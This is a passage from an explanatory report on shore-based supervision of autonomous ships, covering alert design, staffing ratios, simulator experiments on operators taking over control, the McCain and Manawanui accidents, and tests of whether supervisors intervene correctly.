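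An operator who opened a list of active alerts at noon would have seen none of the 18 oil alarms, because they had all cleared. The bridge standard requires a history list that keeps each message with its times, but the operator has to think to open it. A line such as "18 oil alarms since 05:00, all cleared" on the first screen would make the pattern obvious.

*Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems* (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018) did test a summary of changes. In the experiment, 22 students monitored nine values, such as wind strength and thruster power, for a simulated vessel that used its thrusters to hold position. When an alarm sounded, they chose one of six responses, from "OK" to detaching the vessel from its work. In half the scenarios, they stopped monitoring two minutes before the alarm to do an unrelated task. Also in half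 the scenarios, arrows marked the values that had risen or fallen significantly.

| Condition | Correct responses | Average time for a correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Watched throughout, no arrows | 80% | About 15 seconds |
| Interrupted, no arrows | 58% | 26 seconds |
| Interrupted, with arrows | 78% | 24 seconds |

The arrows almost cancelled out the interruption's effect on accuracy but saved only two or three seconds. Van der Kleij and colleagues suggest that the students still had to remember what they had been doing, which the arrows didn't show. The arrows didn't help students who had watched throughout. A centre could therefore show the summary only to a supervisor who has just been attending to another ship.

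The students took about 25 seconds even though they had clear decision rules in front of them and had been away for only two minutes. Porathe's drawing shows a countdown with 36 seconds left, which would leave little time for anyone who first saw it then.

The supervisor can also catch up by watching a replay. Replaying five minutes of radar at ten times normal speed takes 30 seconds, about as long as the supervisor has for the moderate turn after a 12-minute alert. A trail of past positions behind each ship on the chart shows much of the same history without the wait. Neither Porathe nor van der Kleij and colleagues tested a replay.

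The supervisor may also miss events because the link has failed. For short gaps, Porathe proposes a "digital twin", a copy of the ship's decision software running ashore on the same data. When the link drops, the copy continues from the last known situation and shows what the ship is probably doing. The copy would miss a turn by another ship during the gap unless it received that ship's AIS data by another route. Porathe expects such a simulation to become outdated quickly.

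### If nobody answers

Conventional ships have a watch alarm in case the officer falls asleep or collapses. IMO's *Recommendation on Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* describes a system that monitors activity on the bridge. It alerts the officer first and then, if the officer doesn't respond, the master or another qualified officer. A remote centre could escalate alerts the same way. MUNIN's plan for about 100 ships had three control rooms, each with six operators and a senior supervisor, so an unanswered alert could go to a neighbouring operator and then to the senior supervisor.

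Suppose the system waits one minute for the first operator to respond, and a colleague then needs one minute to reach the screen and two to understand the encounter. If the alert comes 12 minutes before the CPA, a 90-degree turn would still leave 1.35 miles between the ships. If it comes six minutes before, the colleague would be ready only two minutes before the CPA, when neither turn helps.

In Porathe's concept, the software carries out its plan when the countdown reaches zero, whether or not anyone has answered, so the ship still acts if the connection is lost or the operator is absent. He insists that the software should never hand control to an unprepared person.

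This requires the software to have a plan, although it may have called for help because it lacked a good one. Porathe accepts that it won't always have one. Designers can make such cases rarer by having the software look for a manoeuvre that is safe whatever the answer is. In the crossing encounter, own ship has to keep clear whether the target is a cargo ship or a trawler, so an early turn that passes well behind it, clear of any nets, would work in both cases.

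### How many ships can one person watch?

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can handle with a number called fan-out:

fan-out = (time a ship can be left alone / time each interaction takes) + 1

MUNIN allotted ten minutes per ship each hour, which left each ship alone for 50 minutes, and 50/10 + 1 gives six ships. The added one is the ship that the supervisor is dealing with. If coastal traffic means that a ship can be left for only 20 minutes, the number falls to three. The six-ship figure is flawed because it leaves the operator no spare time, and Porathe now jokes that he would choose five ships and ten minutes for coffee.

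MUNIN's number has also had little testing. In *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) notes that the project's report doesn't explain how the team tested it and marks the results as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues point out in their review that current interfaces are poorly suited to monitoring even one uncrewed vessel.

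The formula looks most generous under supervision by exception. If a ship needs help once in eight hours and each case takes 15 minutes, fan-out is 480/15 + 1, or 33 ships. But fan-out assumes that the ships take turns. If the *n* ships call at random, on average once every *m* minutes each, and a case takes *s* minutes, the chance that another ship calls during a case is

1 − e<sup>−(*n* − 1)*s*/*m*</sup>

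With six ships that is 14%, which would happen nearly once in an eight-hour shift. With 33 ships it is 63%.

Real alerts can also come in clusters, because fog, a failed satellite link or a faulty software update can affect every ship at the same time. In one example, a supervisor has three ships, each in its own copy of the crossing encounter, and all three send an alert 12 minutes before the closest point of approach (CPA). If the supervisor handles them one at a time, spending four minutes on each before ordering a 90-degree turn, the first ship passes at 1.35 miles and the second at 0.55. The supervisor finishes with the third just as it reaches the CPA.

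The number of ships a centre can safely supervise depends on its busiest quarter of an hour and on what the ships do while they wait for an operator. Waiting does less harm if every ship can turn safely on its own. A centre can also keep operators in reserve, but this reduces how much staffing it saves.

### Experiments with more than one ship

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) put 32 gamers and navigators in charge of either one or three simulated vessels. In one event the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and in another the participant had to detect it. Participants had 20 or 60 seconds to act. They performed worse with three vessels, with less time and without a decision support system. Neither group did better overall.

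Arholm's thesis compared supervising one, three and six ships, but it had only 13 participants, each assigned to one fleet size. They watched the ships for four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident such as a rudder failure. The setup deliberately had no audible alarms or pop-up messages, so it tested whether people noticed problems unaided.

| Ships per person | Rated workload | Average reaction time |
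|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 2.6 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 2.7 | 52 seconds |

People supervising more ships reported a higher workload and lower awareness. Reaction time and passing distance did not differ significantly, but with four or five people per group, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. Participants who felt more aware also thought they had performed better, but Arholm found no significant link between how aware they felt and how far from the other ship they passed. A centre that asks its operators whether they can manage another ship may therefore get an unreliable answer.

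Switching between systems causes part of the difficulty. In *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), 12 students did the same total amount of work with either one automated system at a time or two at once. One type of system positioned a vessel, and the other assigned unmanned vehicles to tasks. With two systems at once, average workload on the NASA-TLX rose from 40 to 48, and self-rated awareness fell. Awareness fell further when the two systems were of different types, which suggests that six sister ships would be easier to follow than a mixed fleet. In a second experiment with 22 students, showing the systems' reasoning raised accuracy from about 75% to 82%.

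Man and Persson describe another risk, the carryover effect, in which an operator attributes information about one vessel to another. An operator who has just left a ship in fog might apply the fog rules to the next ship, which is in clear weather. Porathe's weather symbol and a large ship name in a fixed place would both help prevent this.

*EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (2022) measured operators' brain activity and found a significant change in stress when they had more ships or faced harsh weather, but not when there was a risk of accident. If stress doesn't change in response to danger, a centre can't use it to tell whether an operator has noticed the danger.

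### Boredom and the quiet watch

Porathe thinks that keeping operators alert will be a bigger problem than having too many ships to supervise, since much of shipping is uneventful days on the open sea. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, participants watched a clock hand for occasional double steps. Arholm recounts that their performance dropped sharply after about half an hour.

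Veitch and colleagues compared 5 and 30 minutes of passive monitoring. The longer wait affected boredom, but this had only minor effects on performance. The result is mildly reassuring for short spells at the screen, but it is little evidence about a watch of several hours, because the longest wait ended at about the time Mackworth's participants began to fail.

Giving operators more ships to relieve boredom also makes overlapping calls more likely. Porathe proposes varying the work over a shift instead, mixing port entrances and narrow channels with ocean passages and changing the number of ships to match. None of the studies described here tested such a schedule. A watch alarm can check that somebody is at the desk, but that person can reset it without looking at any of the ships.

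### Published staffing ratios

Companies expect each operator to handle more vessels. In *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*, Gilissen (2026) describes a shift from one vessel per operator to several. Few companies publish how many vessels each operator oversees, and Haagensen gives no ratio for Ocean Infinity's surveillance vessels.

Massterly, which runs a remote operations centre in Norway, received approval to operate one vessel from shore in July 2025 and two per operator in October, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. In February 2026 it began a trial of one operator supervising the container ship Yara Birkeland and the ferries Marit and Therese. All three still had bridge teams aboard, who could deal with a second problem while the operator ashore was busy with the first. The trial can therefore show whether one person can follow three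 ships, but not whether this would be safe without bridge teams.

Supervision of larger numbers of ships by one person has been studied only hypothetically. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, researchers asked experts to imagine captaining ten ferries from a shore control centre. In the accompanying sea trial, five participants practised overriding a single vessel.

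## Taking control: approval, override and handover

After an alert, the supervisor can approve the software's proposal, veto a manoeuvre, change the plan, steer by hand or order the ship into its fallback state. This is the safe condition the ship enters by itself when neither normal automation nor a person can continue. Supervisors hesitate, misread screens and lose their link to the ship, so designers also have to decide what the ship does in each case if the supervisor does nothing.

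| Control | What the supervisor does | What the ship does if the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts the proposed turn | Holds its course until the proposal expires |
| Veto | Stops a turn that the software has announced | Turns when the countdown ends |
| Change the plan | Enters another heading, speed or track | Follows the plan that was active before |
| Steer by hand | Takes over rudder and engine | Keeps the last order until a timer on board cancels it |
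| Order the fallback state | Tells the ship to stop, wait or leave the area | Enters the fallback by itself when its waiting time runs out |

### Approving, vetoing and changing a plan

How long a proposal stays valid depends on how fast the ship turns. The examples so far assumed instant turns, but here own ship turns at 30 degrees a minute and keeps its speed. The table shows the latest time the rudder can move for the ships in the crossing encounter to pass half a mile apart.

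| Turn to starboard | Latest start, after the encounter begins | Time then left to the original CPA |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4 min 13 s | 12 min 2 s |
| 45° | 7 min 46 s | 8 min 29 s |
| 60° | 9 min 22 s | 6 min 53 s |
| 90° | 10 min 35 s | 5 min 40 s |

A system that waits for approval should therefore replace the 30-degree proposal with a 45-degree one after about four minutes, and then propose larger turns as each one becomes insufficient. If nobody has answered after ten and a half minutes, none of these turns is enough and the ship is still heading north. A designer can avoid this by letting the software act alone shortly before the last turn becomes insufficient. The supervisor's role then changes partway through the encounter from approving a turn to vetoing one. The screen has to make this change obvious, because a supervisor who still believes that silence means "no" would consent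 to the turn without realizing it.

Changing the plan takes longer than pressing a button, so if the countdown keeps running, the ship may start turning while the supervisor is still typing. Pausing the countdown while the editor is open avoids this, but a supervisor who opens the editor and then switches to another ship will have vetoed the manoeuvre by accident. A reasonable compromise is to pause the countdown for a few seconds at a time, and never past the latest time the manoeuvre can safely start.

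The software should also simulate the new plan before accepting it. For example, a supervisor who thinks a 30-degree turn is too large might halve it. Even at the start of the encounter, a turn to 015° would bring the ships within 0.24 nautical miles of each other, closer than if own ship did nothing.

In most encounters, the supervisor only needs to order a new heading, and the autopilot carries it out. Steering by hand makes sense when the autopilot or the navigation software has failed, or when the ship is in a space too tight for heading orders. It is the riskiest of the five controls to start using, because control of the rudder and engine has to pass from one controller to another while the ship is moving.

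### A handover in five steps

Suppose own ship is halfway through its turn, passing 015° with the rudder 10 degrees to starboard, when the supervisor decides to take the helm. A safe handover would go like this:

1. **Request.** The supervisor asks for steering, engine or both. The software keeps steering.
2. **Display.** The supervisor's station shows the actual rudder angle, engine power, heading and mode, and which station has control. The supervisor's own lever moves to 10 degrees to starboard to match the rudder.
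3. **Acceptance.** The supervisor checks these values and accepts control.
4. **Confirmation.** The ship switches to the supervisor's station in a single step and reports that it has done so. The supervisor makes a small change of rudder and sees the ship respond.
5. **Release.** The software stops sending steering orders and marks itself as inactive. It can go on tracking traffic and giving advice.

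Control engineers call the matching in the second step bumpless transfer. Without it, a lever set amidships would centre the rudder at takeover. Own ship would stop turning at roughly 015°, the heading that brings the ships closer together.

The link may fail partway through a handover, so the record of who has control has to be kept on the ship. A supervisor who has accepted control but received no confirmation must assume that the software is still steering. If the ship has in fact switched to the supervisor's control and receives nothing more from shore, its timer starts the fallback.

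The handover sequence also depends on the current controller working. Frozen software can't release control, so the supervisor needs an override that takes control without the other side's agreement. The IMO Code requires one. The override is for emergencies, and a crew that uses it every day for routine changes of control loses the protection of a handover that both sides must agree to.

### USS John S. McCain

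On 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the Singapore Strait when it turned into the tanker's path. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that steering control had been available the whole time.

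The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both steering and speed, and told a second sailor to take over the speed at the neighbouring touchscreen, the lee helm. During that transfer, the steering moved to the lee helm too. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the three sailors at the consoles all denied causing this. The Navy concluded that one of them must have, because it found no malfunction in the system's logs.

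In the bridge system's normal mode, sailors at both stations have to press a button before steering transfers from one to the other. The captain had switched to a backup mode, in which any station can take the steering alone, meant to let sailors elsewhere steer if an attack destroys the bridge. He preferred the backup mode because the normal mode had become hard to trust. The navigation system had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and most quickly fixed.

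Nobody had requested a transfer of steering, and neither station had knowingly accepted one. Each screen named the station in control, but in a small box with green text slightly larger than 12 point. The lee helm had not matched the rudder either. According to the Navy's report, as recounted in The Diplomat (2017), the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current. When control moved, the rudders went to zero, and the current began to push the ship left.

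The helmsman turned the wheel, felt no response and reported a loss of steering. The sailors then finished transferring the speed controls, but the transfer had unlinked the two propellers, and the lee helmsman slowed only the port one. The ship swung harder to the left. The captain saw a rudder indicator at zero and could not understand why the ship was turning.

The last confusion was about the override. There was a large red button at the helm and another at the stern, and pressing either one moved steering to that station. Many of the crew thought the button on the bridge sent control to the stern. So when the stern station took over at 5:23:01, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button there to help, and took control back. The stern regained it at 5:23:27. The ships collided 31 seconds later, three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

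PassageMaker's *NTSB Report McCain Collision* reprints the NTSB's finding that the crew would probably have avoided the collision if they had pressed the override on the bridge when the steering seemed to fail. The board also found that the written procedures didn't describe how to transfer control, and that the touchscreen design made the crew's errors more likely.

The NTSB named the Navy's poor oversight, which led to inadequate training and procedures, as the probable cause. A Navy spokesman stressed the crew's complacency, while Miller and colleagues argue that the Navy punished sailors for failing to master a flawed system. For designers, the most useful detail is the captain's choice of mode. False alarms had led an experienced captain to switch off the two-sided handover. A handover that is safe only in the normal mode offers little protection, because people leave that mode when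 they stop trusting the automation.

The Navy later decided to replace the touchscreen controls with mechanical ones, Professional Mariner reports. The NTSB, quoted in Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision*, stressed that mechanical throttles let the operator feel and see their position. But an ordinary lever stays where the last person left it, so its position may not match the ship's actual setting at the next transfer. A motorised lever that follows the rudder while inactive would avoid this mismatch and still let the operator feel and see its position.

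### HMNZS Manawanui

According to Daily Cargo News' *Final sinking report finds additional causes* (2025), the New Zealand navy's survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was working off the coast of Samoa on 5 October 2024 when the crew tried to turn to starboard and the ship did not respond. She was half a nautical mile from a reef and heading towards it at 6 knots, which left five minutes before she would reach it.

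The crew of HMNZS Manawanui didn't realise that the autopilot was still engaged and concluded that the thruster controls had failed, according to New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). Standard procedure for such a failure should have led them to check that the ship was under manual control, but nobody did. NZ Herald reports that the ship struck a reef at 11 knots and that the crew took ten minutes to regain full control of her propulsion by disengaging the autopilot. The 75 people aboard escaped, and the ship sank the next day.

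The court's final report lists twelve contributing factors behind the direct cause, including gaps in training, poor supervision, haste and distraction, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's summary, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). A clearer autopilot light might have saved the ship, but it wouldn't have addressed most of these factors.

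Human factors researchers use the term "mode confusion" for this kind of error, in which people act as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. The crews of the McCain and the Manawanui both looked for an equipment fault, but steering on the McCain had moved to another station without anyone intending it, and the Manawanui's autopilot was still steering when the crew thought they were.

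### What carries over to autonomous ships

An autonomous ship has more modes than either of these vessels and can be steered from more places, so its supervisors will be at least as prone to this mistake. A simple remedy is to treat any movement of an inactive control as a sign of confusion. If a supervisor moves the lever while the software is steering, the station should immediately sound an alert and display in large type: "Autopilot has control. Press here to take over." On the Manawanui, a message like that would have given the crew reason to doubt, within seconds, that the thrusters had failed.

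A bolder design would disengage the autopilot when someone moves the lever, as pressing the brake disengages a car's cruise control. Taking control was too hard, or at least too easy to forget, on the Manawanui, but too easy on the McCain. The design can therefore differ according to who is steering. A person at the active station could take over from software with one deliberate movement, while taking over from another person would require both to agree, except in an emergency. Under the first rule, though, someone ashore could interrupt a good turn by accidentally bumping the lever.

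The NTSB also criticised the decision to rearrange the McCain's controls close to other ships. Supervisors of autonomous ships often can't avoid taking control near other ships, because difficult encounters trigger the software's requests for help. But they can finish planned handovers, such as a change of shift, before traffic builds up.

Some of what went wrong would be easier to prevent on an autonomous ship. Software can match the lever to the rudder every time and block a transfer until someone has accepted it. A navigation system with a chart could also have detected that the Manawanui was heading for a reef, which an ordinary autopilot does not do. But both ships had several people on the bridge who could see the water and feel the ship turn, and the McCain also had sailors at a second steering station. A lone operator ashore has none of these advantages and must work through a radio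 link. The two accidents show how a handover can fail but not how often, because investigators do not examine handovers that go well.

### Unsafe control actions

Analysts have tried to list such failures before they happen. They take each action a person can perform and ask what would happen if it were missing, unnecessary, too early, too late, too short, too long or of the wrong size. A control action is unsafe if it could cause harm in a particular context, so the same order can be right in one encounter and wrong in another. Zhang and colleagues found in their review that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

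While an operator is only supervising, the main control action is switching to manual control. The operator can fail to take over when necessary, take over without need, or take over at the wrong time. In the crossing encounter, an operator who interrupts a correct turn at 015° takes over without need. Designers may overlook this mistake because they worry more about supervisors who do nothing.

An operator who is steering can get more things wrong, including the rudder angle, the thrust and communication with colleagues. One analysis in the review found about 51% more scenarios to consider for decisions under remote control than under supervision. These are possible scenarios, so the figure doesn't mean that operators make 51% more errors when they steer.

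The review also sorts encounters by who detects the problem and who solves it:

| Who detects the problem | What happens next | Typical human error |
|---|---|---|
| The software | The operator accepts its proposal | Accepting a bad plan |
| The software | The operator rejects the proposal and steers | Wrong rudder or thrust, or poor timing |
| The software, which has no proposal | The operator steers | The same, with less help |
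| Only the operator | The operator steers | The same, without an alert |
| Nobody | The hazard remains | Missing it because information is late, wrong or unreadable |

An approval button helps only in the first two cases. In the fourth, such as when only the supervisor has seen the drifting yacht, there is no proposal to reject and no countdown to stop, so the override must always be available.

The view available also affects what people do after taking over. In a simulator experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, an operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre when a camera picture was added to the radar data, slowing down before turning sharply. The operator said a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier and better assessment.

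### A time budget for the crossing encounter

Whether a takeover works depends on the total time its steps take. The best figures for people who have to walk to the controls come from Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, published in September 2025. They treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from its master's point of view, since the master leaves it to junior officers until they call for help. They surveyed 47 masters about these calls.

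In the most stressful calls, masters needed an average of 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation, and had 8.1 minutes before it was too late. Experience made almost no difference to how long they said they needed in general. The estimates varied widely, and some for emergencies were as long as ten minutes. These figures are recollections from a small group of volunteers, so they suit rough planning better than a safety case.

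The next table combines that average with assumed times for the other steps. The operator ashore is already at the desk but has been attending to another ship.

| Step | Operator ashore | Officer called to the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 10 s | Included below |
| Understand the encounter | 60 s | 3 min 6 s, including the walk |
| Decide | 30 s | 30 s |
| Take control in five steps | 20 s | 20 s |
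| Command reaches the rudder | 5 s | 5 s |
| **Total** | **2 min 5 s** | **4 min 1 s** |
| Latest alert for a 30° turn | 2 min 8 s into the encounter | 12 s into the encounter |
| Latest alert for a 90° turn | 8 min 30 s into the encounter | 6 min 34 s into the encounter |

These limits already include the ship's turning time. Compared with an instant turn, this leaves about half a minute less to order the 30-degree turn and nearly two minutes less to order the 90-degree one. The difference matters most when the alert comes late. With six minutes' notice, the time left to order the 90-degree turn falls from two and a quarter minutes to 20 seconds.

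Rødseth's condition for constrained autonomy requires the system's deadline to be longer than the operator's maximum response time. In this budget, if the alert sounds as the encounter begins and the plan is a 30-degree turn, the deadline is 4 minutes 13 seconds. The operator ashore meets it comfortably, and the officer meets it with 12 seconds to spare. But the officer's figure is an average, and the condition uses the maximum. If a master needs ten minutes to arrive and understand the situation, the total is 10 minutes 55 seconds, which is 20 seconds too long even for the 90-degree turn. A company that relies on someone elsewhere on board must therefore plan for the slowest response it considers acceptable, and either alert that person earlier or have the software act without them.

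A supervisor can save some of the available time by ordering a new heading instead of taking the helm, which skips most of the handover. A better briefing could save more. In the 37 most stressful calls for which answers were available, masters rated the junior officer's handover as effective in 27 and the bridge's alarms and messages as effective in only 18. Wróbel and colleagues point out that someone taking over an autonomous ship would, at least at first, have only the automated messages.

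### Twenty seconds or sixty

Veitch and colleagues ran their experiment, which gave people 20 or 60 seconds to act, with simulated passenger ferries in NTNU's Shore Control Lab. All 32 participants dealt first with a problem that the automation detected and then with one they had to detect themselves. Practice may therefore have improved the second attempt, so the two are hard to compare.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same experiment to examine a collision scenario. An 8.4-metre ferry was crossing a canal in Trondheim at 3 knots. When a boat came within 40 metres, the automation correctly stopped the ferry to let it pass, but this put the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant had to notice the danger and take over. The table shows how many participants did so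 in time.

| | 20 s, with a warning | 20 s, no warning | 60 s, with or without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ferry, light traffic | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Three ferries, heavy traffic | 75% | 0% | 100% |

Everyone who had a minute took over in time, regardless of the other conditions. With 20 seconds, a warning and a lighter task each made a large difference. The 32 sessions covered eight combinations of conditions, so some of these percentages may be based on only a few people, and the difference between 75% and zero is less precise than it looks. The evidence for the overall effect of time is much stronger.

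In ten sessions, the boats collided before the participant took over. Three of the other 22 ended in a collision after the takeover. Taking control in time didn't guarantee a good manoeuvre, so Cheng and colleagues also rated each takeover by whether both boats were still at least the combined length of the two vessels away. Using a model, they estimated the chance of an adequate takeover at about 69% with 60 seconds available and 20% with 20 seconds. Some of that gain comes from rating takeovers by distance, because a person with more time can take over while the boats are further away.

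Navigators may have had no advantage over gamers because the task required little seamanship. Participants had to move a small ferry away from two boats, without interpreting any rules or calling another officer by radio. Operators of seagoing ships may still need seamanship. The experimenters also told participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they saw and heard the warning, so the results do not account for the time it takes to notice an alert or for people who never notice it. Sixty seconds was enough for a ferry in a canal, but the bow of a loaded cargo ship might not move far in that time.

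### When nobody can take control

If the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, the ship has to reach its fallback state on its own. Possible fallbacks include stopping, holding position, anchoring, following the planned route at reduced speed, or heading for a waiting area. Each is safe only in some places. Anchoring, for example, doesn't work in deep water. Holding position also requires thrusters that many cargo ships don't have.

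Stopping as a fallback also takes time, and starting late can cause a collision. Suppose own ship slows steadily from 12 knots and needs six minutes to stop, covering 0.6 nautical miles. If it begins within the first nine and a half minutes of the crossing encounter, the target passes at least half a mile ahead. If it begins after 12 minutes, own ship reaches the target's track at the same time as the target, and they collide. Without the fallback, they would have passed 0.35 miles apart.

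The software therefore has to check a fallback against the traffic, as it does any other manoeuvre, and keep one ready that works from the ship's present position. Here it could plan to stop during the first nine minutes, switch to a sharp starboard turn for the next, and after that use simulation to choose the least bad option. A supervisor who presses the fallback button needs to see which of these the ship will perform. They should still be able to steer by hand after pressing it, because they may realise a moment later that stopping was wrong.

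The ship also needs a rule for leaving the fallback. If it resumes its voyage as soon as the link returns, it may start moving while an operator is still working out why it stopped. A safer rule is to wait until a named person has completed the handover sequence and either taken the helm or approved a new plan.

Where ships have little room to manoeuvre, remote operation may be unfeasible without a dependable fallback. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN studied remotely steered inland vessels and identified 11 main areas of risk. It concluded that safe operation is not yet feasible without significant safeguards, and that a complete loss of the data connection is still a critical concern. On a river, a vessel that loses its link may have a bank on one side and oncoming traffic on the other, and the current keeps moving it after the engine has stopped.

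## Testing whether supervisors intervene when they should

A supervisor with good controls and enough time can still accept a bad plan, or take over from software that was doing well. DNV's *simaros safe autonomous shipping*, a project page about a navigation system on the Norwegian ferry Bastø 6, describes the goal as an interface that lets the crew make "correct and timely interventions". To measure whether supervisors do this, experimenters need encounters where the right response is known, including some where the supervisor should leave the software alone.

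### Eight encounters in a fjord

Researchers in Norway built such a test in a full-mission bridge simulator. They chose eight difficult encounters from records of 1,010 ferry crossings in Storfjorden, on the northwest coast. In several, the real ships had departed from the COLREGs. The own ship was an 80-metre container feeder with good manoeuvrability, in a part of the fjord three to four nautical miles wide.

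The researchers drew each avoiding manoeuvre in advance and had the simulator's autopilot follow it, instead of running navigation software. This let them make the "software" wrong on purpose and in the same way for everyone. Every participant also faced the same traffic until they intervened, whereas in an ordinary navigation exercise, two officers who steer differently soon face different encounters.

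Three experts independently judged whether a supervisor ought to intervene. Under the method, a scenario on which the experts disagree is left out.

The participant waits away from the bridge until the ship meets a difficult situation. The researchers then call the participant in and explain that the system has detected a possible conflict. An extra chart display shows the original route and the planned detour, but no reasons. The manoeuvre begins one to two minutes after the notice, and the participant has to decide by then whether to take over. The researchers chose this notice period as a compromise between giving the participant time to decide and having a reliable forecast. In some scenarios the plan is to hold course, because another ship should give way.

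### Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy

The crossing encounter can provide two test scenarios. In one, the software plans the 12-degree starboard turn, which leaves 0.13 nautical miles between the ships. In the other, it plans the 30-degree turn, which leaves 0.85. If the company wants at least half a nautical mile between ships, the supervisor should stop the first turn and allow the second.

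| | Bad plan (12° turn) | Good plan (30° turn) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor intervenes in time | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Supervisor doesn't intervene, or is too late | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

Sensitivity is the share of bad plans that the supervisor stops in time:

sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN)

Specificity is the share of good plans that the supervisor leaves alone:

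specificity = TN / (TN + FP)

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

One participant in Storfjorden intervened in all four scenarios that needed it, which gives a sensitivity of 1, and in three of the four that didn't. Specificity was therefore 1/4, or 0.25, and accuracy was 5/8, or 0.625. Someone who took over every time without looking at the traffic would also have a sensitivity of 1, with an accuracy of 0.5.

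### What the 56 runs found

Seven deck officers each sailed the eight scenarios in random order, which makes 56 runs. The numbers of true positives and true negatives happened to be equal, as did the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Half the runs, and so four of the eight scenarios, must therefore have needed an intervention, and overall sensitivity, specificity and accuracy must be identical. At least 14 of the 56 decisions were wrong, so all three measures were at most 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

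The participants did well in simple traffic, where the planned track is almost enough to show why the system chose it. If one ship is crossing from starboard and the plan is a starboard turn, the system has evidently detected the other ship and determined that its own must give way. In one scenario, all seven participants correctly intervened.

In another scenario, five of the seven participants intervened needlessly, for an accuracy of 0.29. A ferry gave way to a larger cruise ship even though Rule 15 required the ferry to hold its course, so knowing the rules did not help participants predict what the ferry would do. Two of the five takeovers brought the ships dangerously close together. In interviews afterwards, the participants were unaware of this and thought they had handled the situation well.

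Needless interventions can cause the danger that supervision is meant to prevent. Several participants took over because they wanted to start the manoeuvre as soon as possible, not because they disagreed with the plan, but these interventions still counted as false positives. A "carry out this plan now" button would distinguish impatience from distrust, and would be useful on a real ship too. The fastest participant intervened after 15 seconds, which leaves little time to check a plan against the traffic.

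Participants also differed widely in how readily they took over, with one intervening seven times and another only twice. One of the second participant's interventions was in the scenario where everybody was right to intervene, so that participant's accuracy was between 0.5 and 0.75. The two participants could have had nearly the same accuracy, although the first stopped every bad plan and the second missed at least half of them. A company that hires or trains supervisors by accuracy alone would not see this difference.

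Participants rated how well they had understood the system's reasoning, but their ratings had no clear link with their accuracy or how often they intervened. Seven people are too few to rule out a link, since only a very strong correlation would be statistically significant. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat users' belief that they understood the system as evidence that a display works.

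### One experiment, two publications

Madsen and colleagues almost certainly describe the same runs in their 2023 paper on what students wanted explained. It also has seven participants, eight scenarios, traffic from the same fjord and manoeuvres that a navigator had drawn in advance. Four of its eight suggestions were deliberately poor, which matches the split in the intervention scores. The descriptions of the participants differ slightly, and neither publication states that the runs are the same. Until someone shows otherwise, the two publications should count as one experiment with seven people.

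The 2023 paper also reports that participants, using scales from 0 to 100%, rated the system's reliability at 61% on average and their comfort in relying on it for critical decisions at 44%. Two said that none of its suggestions had been misleading, although half of them were poor suggestions.

None of the poor suggestions would have caused a collision, according to Madsen and colleagues. This makes the scores harder to apply to real emergencies, because a supervisor who overlooks a merely poor suggestion may still stop one that would cause a collision.

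### Nineteen navigators and an adviser

At Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) studied a system at the low end of the automation scale, Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), in *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*. AIM suggests changes of course or speed and leaves the steering to the officer. It can also simulate how the traffic will move to show where a suggestion would lead.

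Nineteen Swedish navigators, seven of them fourth-year students, took part in groups of three. Each commanded one of three ships in the same traffic from a separate bridge. Before each run, they had about ten minutes to write down which ship they would act for, what they would do and what they expected the others to do. Each run took about 25 minutes. Counting each ship separately, there were 30 runs without AIM and 33 with it, and nobody sailed the same scenario both with and without AIM.

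| Comparison | Cases |
|---|---|
| The navigator and AIM acted for the same ship | 44 of 56 |
| The navigator's plan resembled AIM's first suggestion | 40 of 55 |
| The navigator carried out the plan, exactly or roughly | 51 of 58 |
| The navigator foresaw another ship's manoeuvre, exactly or roughly | 67 of 109 |
| AIM probably influenced what the navigator did | 11 of 29 |

The last row counts navigators who departed from their written plan and did what AIM suggested. Some of them might have made the same change without AIM, for example because another ship turned unexpectedly. Estimating AIM's influence would also require counting how often navigators without it ended up doing what it would have suggested. The count also doesn't show whether the eleven navigators were right to change their minds, which the Storfjorden scores measure.

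Weber and colleagues describe the timing of the questionnaire in two ways. They say they switched AIM on after the navigators had written their plans, but also that navigators could use AIM while planning if it was available. If the navigators could already see AIM's advice, some of the agreement between their plans and AIM's may come from copying.

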